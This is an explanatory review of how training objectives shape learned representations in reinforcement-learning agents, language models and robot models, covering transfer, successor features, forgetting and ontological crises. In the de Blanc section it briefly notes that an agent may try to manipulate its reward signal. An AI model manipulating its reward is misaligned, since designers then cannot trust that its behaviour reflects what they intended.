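*Reward prediction for representation learning and reward shaping* (Hlynsson and Wiskott, 2021) uses a three-by-three grid to show how much depends on the first training objective. The agent gets a reward for reaching the rightmost column. Moving right is always the best action, so a policy can treat all the cells as one state, but predicting the discounted reward requires three states, one for each column.

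If the reward moves to the middle column, an agent with three states can learn to go right from the left column and left from the right column. An agent with one state cannot, because it can't tell the columns apart. This is where $\pi^*$-irrelevance differs in practice from the finer abstractions. But the three-state encoder would also fail if the reward moved to the top row, because it does not represent rows.

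Hlynsson and Wiskott trained an encoder to predict reward, using 10,000 random steps in a two-room grid world. The encoder processed the agent's current view and a view of the goal. They compared agents that used this encoder with agents that learned their features end to end. All the agents first trained for 8,000 steps in the two rooms and then had to cross a small room through a gap in a column of lava.

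With ACKTR, an actor-critic method, the agent with the reward-predicting encoder learned the new task fastest, and the change hurt the end-to-end agent most. Hlynsson and Wiskott think the end-to-end agent had probably learned features useful only for maximising reward in the two rooms. Every version did badly with PPO, so the result depends on the learning algorithm.

The layout also changed and lava was a new hazard, so this experiment did not isolate the effect of changing the objective. The researchers did not probe the encoders, so the result does not show that a feature was missing. Lava played no part in the task that trained the reward-predicting encoder, yet one agent using that encoder reached a success rate of about 75%, so the encoder's features must have carried some information about the lava.

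### One maze, 173 goals

A much larger study changed only the goal. In *Investigating the Properties of Neural Network Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Miahi and colleagues (2022) trained DQN agents to reach one location in a 15-by-15 maze. The input image showed the agent's position but not the goal. The researchers then froze each encoder, attached a new value network and trained it to reach another location. They tested each of 150 encoders on 173 goals, including the original one.

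The encoders differed in their auxiliary losses and in the activation function of their last layer. Some used ReLU, the standard choice, with 32 features. Others used the fuzzy tiling activation (FTA), which splits the range of each of the layer's 32 values into 20 bins and outputs one feature per bin. Only a few of the resulting 640 features are active at a time.

Wang and colleagues ranked the goals by similarity to the original goal, accounting for the walls the agent has to walk around. Many ReLU encoders helped with the most similar goals and did better there than FTA encoders. For dissimilar goals, these ReLU encoders did significantly worse than learning from scratch, and nearly as badly as a value network that received the raw image without an encoder. Almost all FTA encoders beat learning from scratch, and their performance hardly depended on how similar the goals were.

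ReLU encoders with 640 features showed the same pattern as the small ones, so the number of features does not explain the difference. The form of the head also mattered, because no pretrained encoder beat learning from scratch when the new value function was linear.

Learning to reach five extra goals, in the corners and the centre of the maze, was the most helpful auxiliary loss for ReLU. Reconstruction and reward prediction were generally not useful. The result for reward prediction seems to conflict with Hlynsson and Wiskott's, but their encoder's input also included the goal, so it could learn to compare the goal with the current view. In the maze, the reward came from one fixed, invisible location, so predicting it required little information about the rest of the maze.

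To measure how specialised an encoder was, Wang and colleagues compared the difference in value between two states, $d_v$, with the distance between their features, $d_s$. With both scaled to a maximum of 1, they defined

$$\text{diversity}=1-\operatorname{average}\left[\min\left(\frac{d_v}{d_s+0.01},\,1\right)\right]$$

over all pairs of states. Suppose two states differ in value by 0.1. If their features are also only 0.1 apart, the ratio is 0.91, which indicates specialisation. If the features are 0.8 apart, the ratio is 0.12. Among ReLU encoders, those with low diversity transferred worse, and every FTA encoder had higher diversity than every ReLU encoder.

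This measure misses the case where the frozen-encoder limit applies. If two states have the same value, $d_v$ and the ratio are both 0, even if the encoder gives the states identical features. Merging the lamp's two settings would therefore not lower an encoder's measured diversity.

The study also doesn't show whether the ReLU encoders had lost the agent's position or stored it in a form that the new value network could not easily use. A position probe could determine which. The better results with FTA show that an encoder trained on a single goal can support many others, and that this depends on the architecture as well as the reward. The earlier transfer results for DQN, PPO and navigation agents were also mixed.

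### Features for many rewards

Another approach prepares the agent for a whole family of rewards in advance. Successor features predict the discounted sum of future features instead of future reward:

$$\psi^\pi(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\varphi_t+\gamma\varphi_{t+1}+\gamma^2\varphi_{t+2}+\dots\big].$$

Here $\varphi_t$ lists features of the step taken at time $t$. If the reward is a weighted sum of them, $r=\varphi\cdot w$, then the Q-value is $\psi^\pi\cdot w$. A new reward only requires new weights, and the agent can compute its new Q-values without further training.

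In the lamp game, let the first feature be the payment and the second be 1 if the game ends with the lamp on. The old reward has the weights $(1,0)$ and the new one $(1,-0.5)$. For an agent at A that has always chosen Go, with the lamp now on, the values are:

| First action | Successor features | Old value | New value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go | (0.9, 1) | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Press | (0.81, 0) | 0.81 | 0.81 |

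The agent can switch from Go to Press as soon as it has the new weights. But this works only because the designer included the lamp in $\varphi$. If the payment were the only feature, no weight would express the new objective.

The new Q-values also hold only if the agent follows its old policy after the first action. One change of action is enough here, but a task that requires several coordinated changes may need more learning. The dynamics must also stay the same. Hlynsson and Wiskott cite work by Lehnert and Littman in which successor features transferred well to new rewards but poorly to new transitions.

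Function encoders learn the features of the reward from examples. Ingebrand, Zhang and Topcu (2024), in *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Function Encoders*, train a network on many reward functions to find a set of basis functions $g_1,\dots,g_b$. They then describe each reward by coefficients, which they estimate from $N$ examples spread evenly over the possible inputs:

$$r(x)\approx\sum_{i=1}^{b}c_i\,g_i(x),\qquad c_i\approx\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}r(x_j)\,g_i(x_j).$$

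The policy receives the reward's coefficients on the basis functions along with the state, so it can adapt to a new reward without changing its weights. The coefficients of a sum of rewards are the sum of their coefficients, so a network trained on one reward for payments and another for leaving the lamp on can also represent the first reward minus half the second. If no training reward depends on the lamp, the basis functions don't have to depend on it either.

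This guarantee covers only the description of the reward. The policy still has to act well for combinations of coefficients it has never received, and its own layers have to keep the features that matter for those combinations. The agent also needs examples of the new reward before it can act on it, and Ingebrand and colleagues leave open how it should collect them.

They tested the method on a version of Ms. Pacman in which the agent had to find a goal from 10,000 examples of the reward. It succeeded 20% more often than other multi-task methods. But the training set included every goal, so the experiment didn't test unforeseen objectives.

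Successor features and function encoders therefore both make it cheap to change objectives within a family, but someone has to choose the family first.

### Does fitness beat truth?

Researchers on human perception similarly debate whether evolution gives animals an accurate picture of the world. The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman argues that it generally does not. Hoffman and Singh (2012) point out that fitness depends on the world, the organism, its state and its action, so perception tuned to fitness can differ from perception tuned to truth. *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* turns this argument into a theorem, which states that a strategy that only maximises expected fitness consistently does better than one that first estimates the true state of the world. The advantage grows with the number of possible perceptions.

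Simulations in this tradition use 11 amounts of a resource, from 1 to 11, and animals that see each amount as either red or green. In one example, the amounts are worth 0, 2, 10, 15, 19, 20, 19, 15, 10, 2 and 0. An animal that sees amounts 4 to 8 as green and the rest as red gets an average of 17.6 from green and 4 from red. With this "interface" strategy, it can see what is good to eat, though very small and very large amounts look the same. A "veridical" strategy preserves the order of the amounts, for example by showing 1 to 5 as red and 6 to 11 as green. Red then averages 9.2 and green 11, so the colours are much less useful. In the simulations, the interface strategies drove the veridical ones to extinction.

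*Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations* (Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues, 2022) replies that animals have many goals but only one perceptual system. Suppose the same animal sometimes needs small amounts, with payoffs that fall steadily from 10 to 0. Under the interface strategy, red and green are now both worth 5 on average, so the colours are useless for this goal. Under the veridical strategy, red is worth 8 and green 2.5.

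Berke and colleagues simulated 1,000 animals over 1,500 generations. In each round an animal knew its current payoff function and could choose accordingly, but the colours it saw did not depend on the goal. Animals with higher payoffs had more offspring, with small random mutations. Each condition had 1,000 simulations:

| Number of payoff functions | Simulations in which a veridical strategy was the most common |
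|---|---|
| 1 | 8% |
| 5 | 12% |
| 200 | more than half |
| 2,000 | 97% |

Even the 8% were mostly accidents, in which the best amounts happened to lie at one end of the scale.

The successful animals' perception was "veridical" only in a modest sense, since they still saw only two colours and could not distinguish 1 from 5. The payoff functions were also smooth, so neighbouring amounts usually had similar payoffs, which favours strategies that group neighbours together. If payoffs were unrelated to the order of the amounts, there would be no reason for perception to preserve that order.

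Dalla Riva, in *Between Interface and Truth*, proves a more general result that covers both sides. Let $f(s)$ be the correct answer for state $s$ in task $f$, and define the distance between two states as the average squared difference over all tasks:

$$\sigma^2(s_1,s_2)=\mathbb{E}_f\big[(f(s_1)-f(s_2))^2\big].$$

A fixed encoder allows perfect answers in all tasks if and only if it never merges two states whose distance is above zero. Suppose each task is to predict the payoff of going from A, and 10% of the tasks include the lamp penalty. The distance between lamp on and lamp off is $0.1\times0.5^2=0.025$, so a perfect encoder must keep the two states separate. If no task includes the penalty, the distance is 0 and merging them adds no error. Adding a task can create new distinctions that the encoder must keep, but it never removes any. If the encoder doesn't have room for all of them,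 the best encoder gives up those whose loss adds the least error on average.

Hoffman's argument applies only partly to deep reinforcement learning. It explains why training on one reward need not produce an accurate representation, but it doesn't show that an encoder with hundreds of features will discard the lamp. The truthful strategy loses in the simulations because the animal has only two colours and uses them for distinctions that aren't useful. An encoder with hundreds of features may have room for both useful and useless distinctions, and value and policy losses don't penalise it for keeping more than it needs.

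The reply by Berke and colleagues also applies to agents that train on many objectives with one encoder, such as the navigation agents that looked for many objects. It applies less to an encoder that receives the current goal as an additional input.

Dalla Riva's distance is an average over the tasks used in the selection process, so an encoder can score perfectly and still merge two states that a new task requires it to distinguish. Many varied objectives make this less likely, especially if the new task resembles them. But the number of objectives alone is a poor guide, because even a thousand rewards create no pressure to represent a lamp if none of them depends on it.

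People don't always prepare for new goals either. In the two experiments in *Dynamic Control Under Changing Goals*, participants did not build causal representations of a changing environment, although the experimenters varied how useful it would be to learn its causal structure. The study is about causal knowledge rather than perception, but it suggests that the prospect of new goals is not enough to make a learner build a general model.

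### Goals that refer to an old ontology

Retraining the encoder can cause a different problem if the objective is written in terms of the old features. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) considers an agent whose goal refers to states or objects in its model of the world (its "ontology"). If the agent replaces the model, its goal may no longer have a clear meaning. For example, an agent might aim to keep a room at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If it adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not basic objects, it is not obvious how to evaluate a state against that goal.

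De Blanc's solution is to translate each new state into a probability distribution over old states. If $U_0$ is the old utility function and $m$ the translation, the new utility of a state $s$ is

$$U_1(s)=\mathbb{E}_{s_0\sim m(s)}\big[U_0(s_0)\big].$$

To find $m$, a search procedure looks for translations in both directions that let each model simulate the other. If we translate a state from the new model into the old one, predict an action's effect there and translate the prediction back, we should get nearly the same result as the new model gives. The two models should also predict the same observations.

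De Blanc tested this method on an agent that believes a corridor has four cells and wants to stand at the right end. The agent then discovers that the corridor has five cells. The best translation found in ten runs matched the ends of the new corridor with the ends of the old one, and split the new middle cell about equally between the two old inner cells. The agent still wanted to stand at the right end, as one would hope. He calls the method ad hoc and says it is not computationally feasible for large models.

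Translating an old goal into a new model cannot add a preference that the goal didn't include. Suppose an agent's old model of the lamp game has only the locations A, B and C, and its new model also includes the lamp. If the translation maps both "A with the lamp on" and "A with the lamp off" to the old state A, the two states get the same utility, and someone still has to decide whether the lamp should be off.

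An ordinary reinforcement learning agent avoids this crisis because its reward is a number supplied from outside, which stays the same when the encoder changes. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because the reward is only a proxy for what the designers want, and the agent may try to manipulate it. But a goal defined by the agent's features can change meaning as the encoder trains. Suppose a designer trains a lamp probe on the encoder and subtracts 0.5 from the reward whenever the probe's output is "on" at the end of a game. If the encoder continues to train, the feature that the probe reads may come to represent something else, and the penalty will then apply to that instead. To prevent this, the designer would have to freeze the encoder, retrain the probe with new labels as the encoder changes, or give the probe its own encoder.

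## Does pretraining on prediction remove the problem?

In most of the agents discussed so far, reward shaped the encoder from the first training step. In language models and many newer robot agents, reward comes much later. A language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text, and a vision-language model learns from images as well. Developers then train the network to earn reward or control a robot. Unlike the isolated encoders, these networks receive gradients from the new task.

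Pretraining on observation prediction teaches the encoder many distinctions that no later reward depends on. In the lamp game, an agent pretrained to predict the screen would already have a lamp feature. Reward training might then erase this feature, sharpen it, or leave it in place unused.

In a language model, the layers act as the encoder, and an output head turns the last layer's features into a score for each possible next token. In GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common method of reward training, the model writes several answers to a question, and a program gives each one a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training then weights each answer by its reward minus the group's average. If two of eight answers are right, the right ones get a weight of 0.75 and the wrong ones get −0.25. If all eight are right, every weight is 0 and the question doesn't change the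 network.

### How many weights change

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models before and after training. Reinforcement learning left 68.5% to 96% of the weights unchanged, compared with 6% to 15% for supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce given answers.

Rounding explains much of this. Most models store their weights in bfloat16, a number format that cannot record a change smaller than about 1/256 of the weight, as *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) explains. For example, a weight of 1 that should become 1.001 stays at 1.

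Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison in *The Path Not Taken*, using a test designed for this format. They found that 36% to 92% of weights were unchanged after reinforcement learning, compared with 0.6% to 18.8% after supervised fine-tuning. When they raised the learning rate, most of the unchanged weights began to change. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained with more precise numbers and got the same performance with almost no unchanged weights. So reinforcement learning seems to change most weights by tiny amounts.

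Tiny changes to many weights can add up to a much larger change in a feature. If a feature is a weighted sum of 1,000 inputs, each equal to 1, and every weight rises by 0.001, the feature rises by 1. The number of unchanged weights is therefore a poor measure of how much the features change.

### Which features change

In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) measured the features directly with a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits a feature vector into many components, only a few of which are active at a time. They trained it on activations from the original model and all later checkpoints together, so that each component kept the same meaning across them.

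When Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct was trained on maths problems with GRPO, only about ten components changed substantially. The largest change was 0.013 in layer 6 and 0.060 in layer 27, close to the output. The components that grew responded to arithmetic signs, mathematical formatting and the start of new steps. Those that shrank responded more to the things and units in the problem.

Du and colleagues then added the growing components to the original model's activations, without any reward training:

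| Share of answers | Original model | With added components | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| in the required format | 0.092 | 0.600 | 0.533 |
| correct and in the required format | 0.050 | 0.192 | 0.175 |

Accuracy measured regardless of format changed much less, so most of the early gain came from writing answers in a form that the grader could parse. Another 2,000 training steps raised this accuracy from 0.300 to 0.408, which suggests some real improvement in reasoning. After reinforcement learning, a related model solved 29 problems that the original model had got wrong. The original model solved all 29 at least once when it had 64 attempts at each.

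These results suggest that short reward training mostly sharpens existing abilities. They don't show that the shrinking components lost information, because a component's activation can fall on average and still differ from one problem to another.

Reward training may also add features. *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (2026) attributes the tool use that Qwen2.5-3B learned through reward to one component found only in the reward-trained model. But the method reserves some components for each model in advance, so this exclusivity is partly built in.

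### A rank-one change in the output head

In July 2026, Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let Gains FADE*, examined how the balance between successes and failures affects the weights. For a question that the model solves with probability $p$, their variant of GRPO follows the gradient

$$p(1-p)\Big[\bar\nabla_S-\tfrac{1}{\delta}\,\bar\nabla_F\Big],$$

where $\bar\nabla_S$ and $\bar\nabla_F$ are the average gradients of the log-probability of successful and failed answers. With $\delta=1$ the two sides balance. With $\delta=0.5$, suppressing failures counts twice as much as reinforcing successes.

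They trained two models, Qwen 2.5 7B and the 32-billion-parameter Code World Model, on 25,000 programming problems. They then subtracted the weights before reinforcement learning from those after it. These are approximate results for the smaller model:

| Measure | Balanced methods | Methods biased towards suppressing failures |
|---|---|---|
| Output head's share of the weight change | under 10% | 90% |
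| Share of the head's change in its largest direction | 61–62% | 78–96% |
| Inner layers | 3.2% | 0.3% |

The last row is apparently the average share per layer, since 28 inner layers then bring the total to about 100%.

A matrix has rank one if it can be written as $ab^\top$ for vectors $a$ and $b$. Decugis and colleagues attribute the near-rank-one change to the variety of failed answers. The features of different failures have little in common, so their contributions mostly cancel, leaving a shared direction that makes tokens unrelated to code less likely. The methods biased towards failures learned quickly at first, but their reward later declined and their answers became less diverse.

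Mukherjee and colleagues found that weight changes have nearly full rank. This is compatible with the new result because rank counts every direction that changed at all, while Decugis and colleagues measured how much of the change lies in the direction that changed most.

A rank-one change in the output head can make a model ignore a feature without erasing it. If $z$ is the representation and $W$ the head, the new scores are

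$$(W+ab^\top)z=Wz+a\,(b\cdot z).$$

Suppose the unit vector $b$ is the direction that encodes the lamp. If $a=-Wb$, the new head's output does not depend on the lamp. The same text still produces the same $z$, so a probe can decode the lamp from it as well as before. An equally simple change in an inner layer could remove the lamp from the features that later layers receive. Erasure therefore depends more on where the change happens than on its rank.

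The shares also don't show that the inner layers stayed the same. If the inner layers change by 1 unit in total, the head's share of the change is 9% when the head changes by 0.1 units and 90% when it changes by 9. Decugis and colleagues measured weights and the correlations between hidden states, but these measurements don't show which variables the inner features gained or lost.

### Forgetting under reward and under imitation

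Shenfeld and colleagues compared how much models forget under reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning. They trained a language model, Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, on maths, science questions and tool use, and a robot model, OpenVLA 7B, on picking up a can. They then tested older skills, such as common-sense reasoning and programming for the language model, and opening and closing drawers for the robot. When both methods performed equally well on the new task, reinforcement learning preserved the old skills much better.

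The best predictor of forgetting was how far the model's outputs on the new task had moved from those of the original model $\pi_0$. They measured this with the KL divergence, which is 0 if the two models give every answer $y$ the same probability:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)=\sum_y \pi_0(y)\log\frac{\pi_0(y)}{\pi(y)}.$$

In a small test with images of digits and clothes, it predicted forgetting with $R^2=0.96$, compared with 0.34 to 0.58 for changes in weights and 0.52 to 0.55 for changes in activations. For the language models, $R^2$ was 0.71.

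A model trained with reinforcement learning tends to stay close to the original model because it learns from its own answers. Suppose a model gives four answers with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the first and third are correct. Dropping the wrong answers and rescaling the rest gives 0.67 and 0.33. The KL divergence of this new distribution from the old one, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$, is 0.51. Fitting a supervised dataset that always gives the third answer would raise it to 1.61. Under simplifying assumptions, Shenfeld and colleagues prove that policy-gradient training converges to the policy closest to the original among those that always earn the reward.

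Reward itself may not be what protects the old skills. In the small test, supervised training on labels chosen to keep the KL divergence low caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. On-policy data also isn't always enough to prevent forgetting. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) trained robot models on one task after another with reinforcement learning and found little forgetting, but this result also depended on a large pretrained model and on LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights.

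Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, looked for the difference inside Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. They identified 297 attention heads (parts of a layer that move information between tokens) that the original model used to answer chemistry questions. After two passes through the training data, the model trained with reinforcement learning still used 72.5% of these heads for those questions, compared with 59.0% for the model trained with supervised fine-tuning. The 297 heads are about half of all the heads in the model, so a random selection of the same size would include about half of them. The supervised figure is therefore not far above chance.

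Rojas Nunez and colleagues found that the model with more reinforcement learning had the larger KL divergence but forgot less. They measured the divergence on the old tasks rather than the new one, so this result does not directly contradict Shenfeld and colleagues.

### What robot training does to vision

Vision-language-action models start as vision-language models and learn to output robot movements, usually by imitating demonstrations. Most of the evidence that this training damages their vision is therefore about narrow supervised learning, not reward.

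Kachaev, Kolosov and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Blind Your VLA*, compared OpenVLA with PrismaticVLM, the vision-language model behind it. PrismaticVLM had to say where a board with a given symbol was, while OpenVLA had to put a carrot on that board. These are their success rates:

| Symbol | PrismaticVLM | OpenVLA |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Odd or even number | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| Laundry symbol | 0.37 | 0.30 |
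| Shape | 0.59 | 0.40 |
| Traffic sign | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| Arrow | 0.47 | 0.26 |
| Weather | 0.62 | 0.32 |
| Public information sign | 0.62 | 0.24 |

Kachaev and colleagues suggest that colour survived because it is useful for controlling the robot and appears in the robot data. But OpenVLA might still recognise a weather symbol and fail to connect it with a movement, so the table alone cannot show that the features are gone.

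When Kachaev and colleagues fine-tuned OpenVLA further on 1,400 demonstrations, a linear probe's accuracy at identifying 100 kinds of objects from the model's visual features fell from 79.88% to 77.48%. This drop is smaller than the one in the table, but the two are not directly comparable because the probe covers a later stage of training.

To prevent the damage, Kachaev and colleagues added a loss that ties the model's features to those of a separate, frozen vision network:

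$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}=-\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}\operatorname{Sim}\big(P(h_j),z_j\big).$$

Here $h_j$ are the robot model's features for image patch $j$, $z_j$ are the frozen network's features for the same patch, and $P$ converts one format into the other. Probe accuracy rose to 82.13%, and the robot did better in 12 of 13 unfamiliar test conditions. On the symbol tasks, the loss gave a clear benefit only for colours and shapes.

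Freezing OpenVLA's own visual encoder led to success rates of only 1% to 5%. Kachaev and colleagues think the frozen features no longer matched the rest of the network as it changed. Freezing may work better at another stage. *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) freezes the vision encoder and the lower half of the language layers during general robot training, then unfreezes everything for the final task.

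Language features can change too. *Generalizable VLA Finetuning via Representation Anchoring and Language-Action Alignment* (2026) measures this with CKA, a similarity score that is 1 when two networks arrange their features in the same way. After ordinary robot training, the score for text features fell to 0.34 in layer 24. Training each layer to match the original model kept the average score at 0.95. A low score shows that the arrangement changed, but identifying which information disappeared would require a probe.

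Other remedies change the data or the weights. *Actions as Language* (2025) describes robot movements in ordinary words, so that the new data look more like the pretraining text. *Bring Back Language to Actions* (2026) merges model weights after robot training to restore lost abilities. If the merge includes weights from the original model, a recovered skill could come from those weights, so its recovery doesn't show that the robot model still had it.

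### Erased or unused?

Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, separated the two processes in supervised fine-tuning. They pretrained a small language model on sequences from an artificial grammar, then continued with sequences that used only half of the grammar's rules. The model soon stopped using the other half in its output. But its features still represented a dropped rule as equivalent to the retained rules with the same meaning, and it could still use dropped rules in the preceding text to predict what came next. Both declined only after far more training.

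They found the same order in a model pretrained on English and French and then fine-tuned on English. It stopped writing French in fewer than 100 steps, but its features for French deteriorated later. If French returned to the training data before those features deteriorated, the model recovered it immediately, but relearning was much slower if French returned afterward.

Lowering the learning rate $\eta$ also delayed the loss of a rule's features more than it delayed the point at which the model stopped using the rule. A steady gradient moves a weight by about $\eta t$ in $t$ steps, while random noise moves it by only about $\eta\sqrt t$. With a learning rate ten times lower, a change driven by a steady gradient should therefore take about 10 times as many steps, and one driven by noise about 100 times as many. The time to stop using a rule followed the first pattern and the time to lose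 its features followed the second, so the unused features seem to be lost through accumulated noise rather than a gradient against them.

Three tests can help to distinguish disuse from erasure:

| Test | If the feature is unused | If the feature is erased |
|---|---|---|
| Train a probe on the frozen network | succeeds | does no better than on a network that never learned the feature |
| Put the information in the context | predictions improve | predictions do not improve |
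| Retrain the old behaviour briefly | returns quickly | returns slowly |

A probe's accuracy should be compared with its accuracy on a network that never learned the information. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) tests image classifiers that no longer predict one of their ten classes. Even when a network had trained without that class from the start, a probe recovered it 45% of the time. Slow retraining is also ambiguous, because the network may have lost plasticity.

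### What longer reward training might do

There is good evidence that pretraining largely removes the problem in short runs. The pretrained models already have many useful features, reinforcement learning changes them little, and it causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. But pretraining doesn't always teach a model what a task requires. Before any robot training, the best vision-language model that Kachaev and colleagues tested located the right laundry symbol only 52% of the time.

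The evidence that long reward training could recreate the problem is less direct. Zhu and colleagues compared five models trained with reward from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model. Three, trained on maths or code, kept 45.5% to 53.8% of their weights unchanged. The other two, from a project with more than 3,000 training steps, kept 36.3% and 38.4% unchanged. These two also trained on a wider mix of tasks, so longer training may not explain the whole difference. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) also finds that more weights change as reward training continues. Neither result shows that any feature disappeared.

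*Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes earlier work on Video PreTraining, in which an agent learned from recorded behaviour before it received reward. When the researchers removed a KL penalty that kept the agent close to its pretrained policy, its performance improved at first and then collapsed. They attributed the collapse to forgetting, but behaviour alone cannot show whether the agent had lost its pretrained features.

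A KL penalty protects a feature only if losing it would change the outputs on the training data. In the lamp game, the penalty would not protect the lamp feature if the pretrained policy ignored the lamp. In the grammar experiment, a penalty for moving the weights away from their pretrained values could preserve even features the model no longer used in its outputs.

The slow drift that Luo and colleagues found could also affect reward training, whose gradients are noisy, but they did not test this. One could test it by applying the three tests throughout a long reinforcement learning run to features that do not affect its reward. A second run with random rewards and the same number of steps would show how much of any loss of these features came from noise alone.
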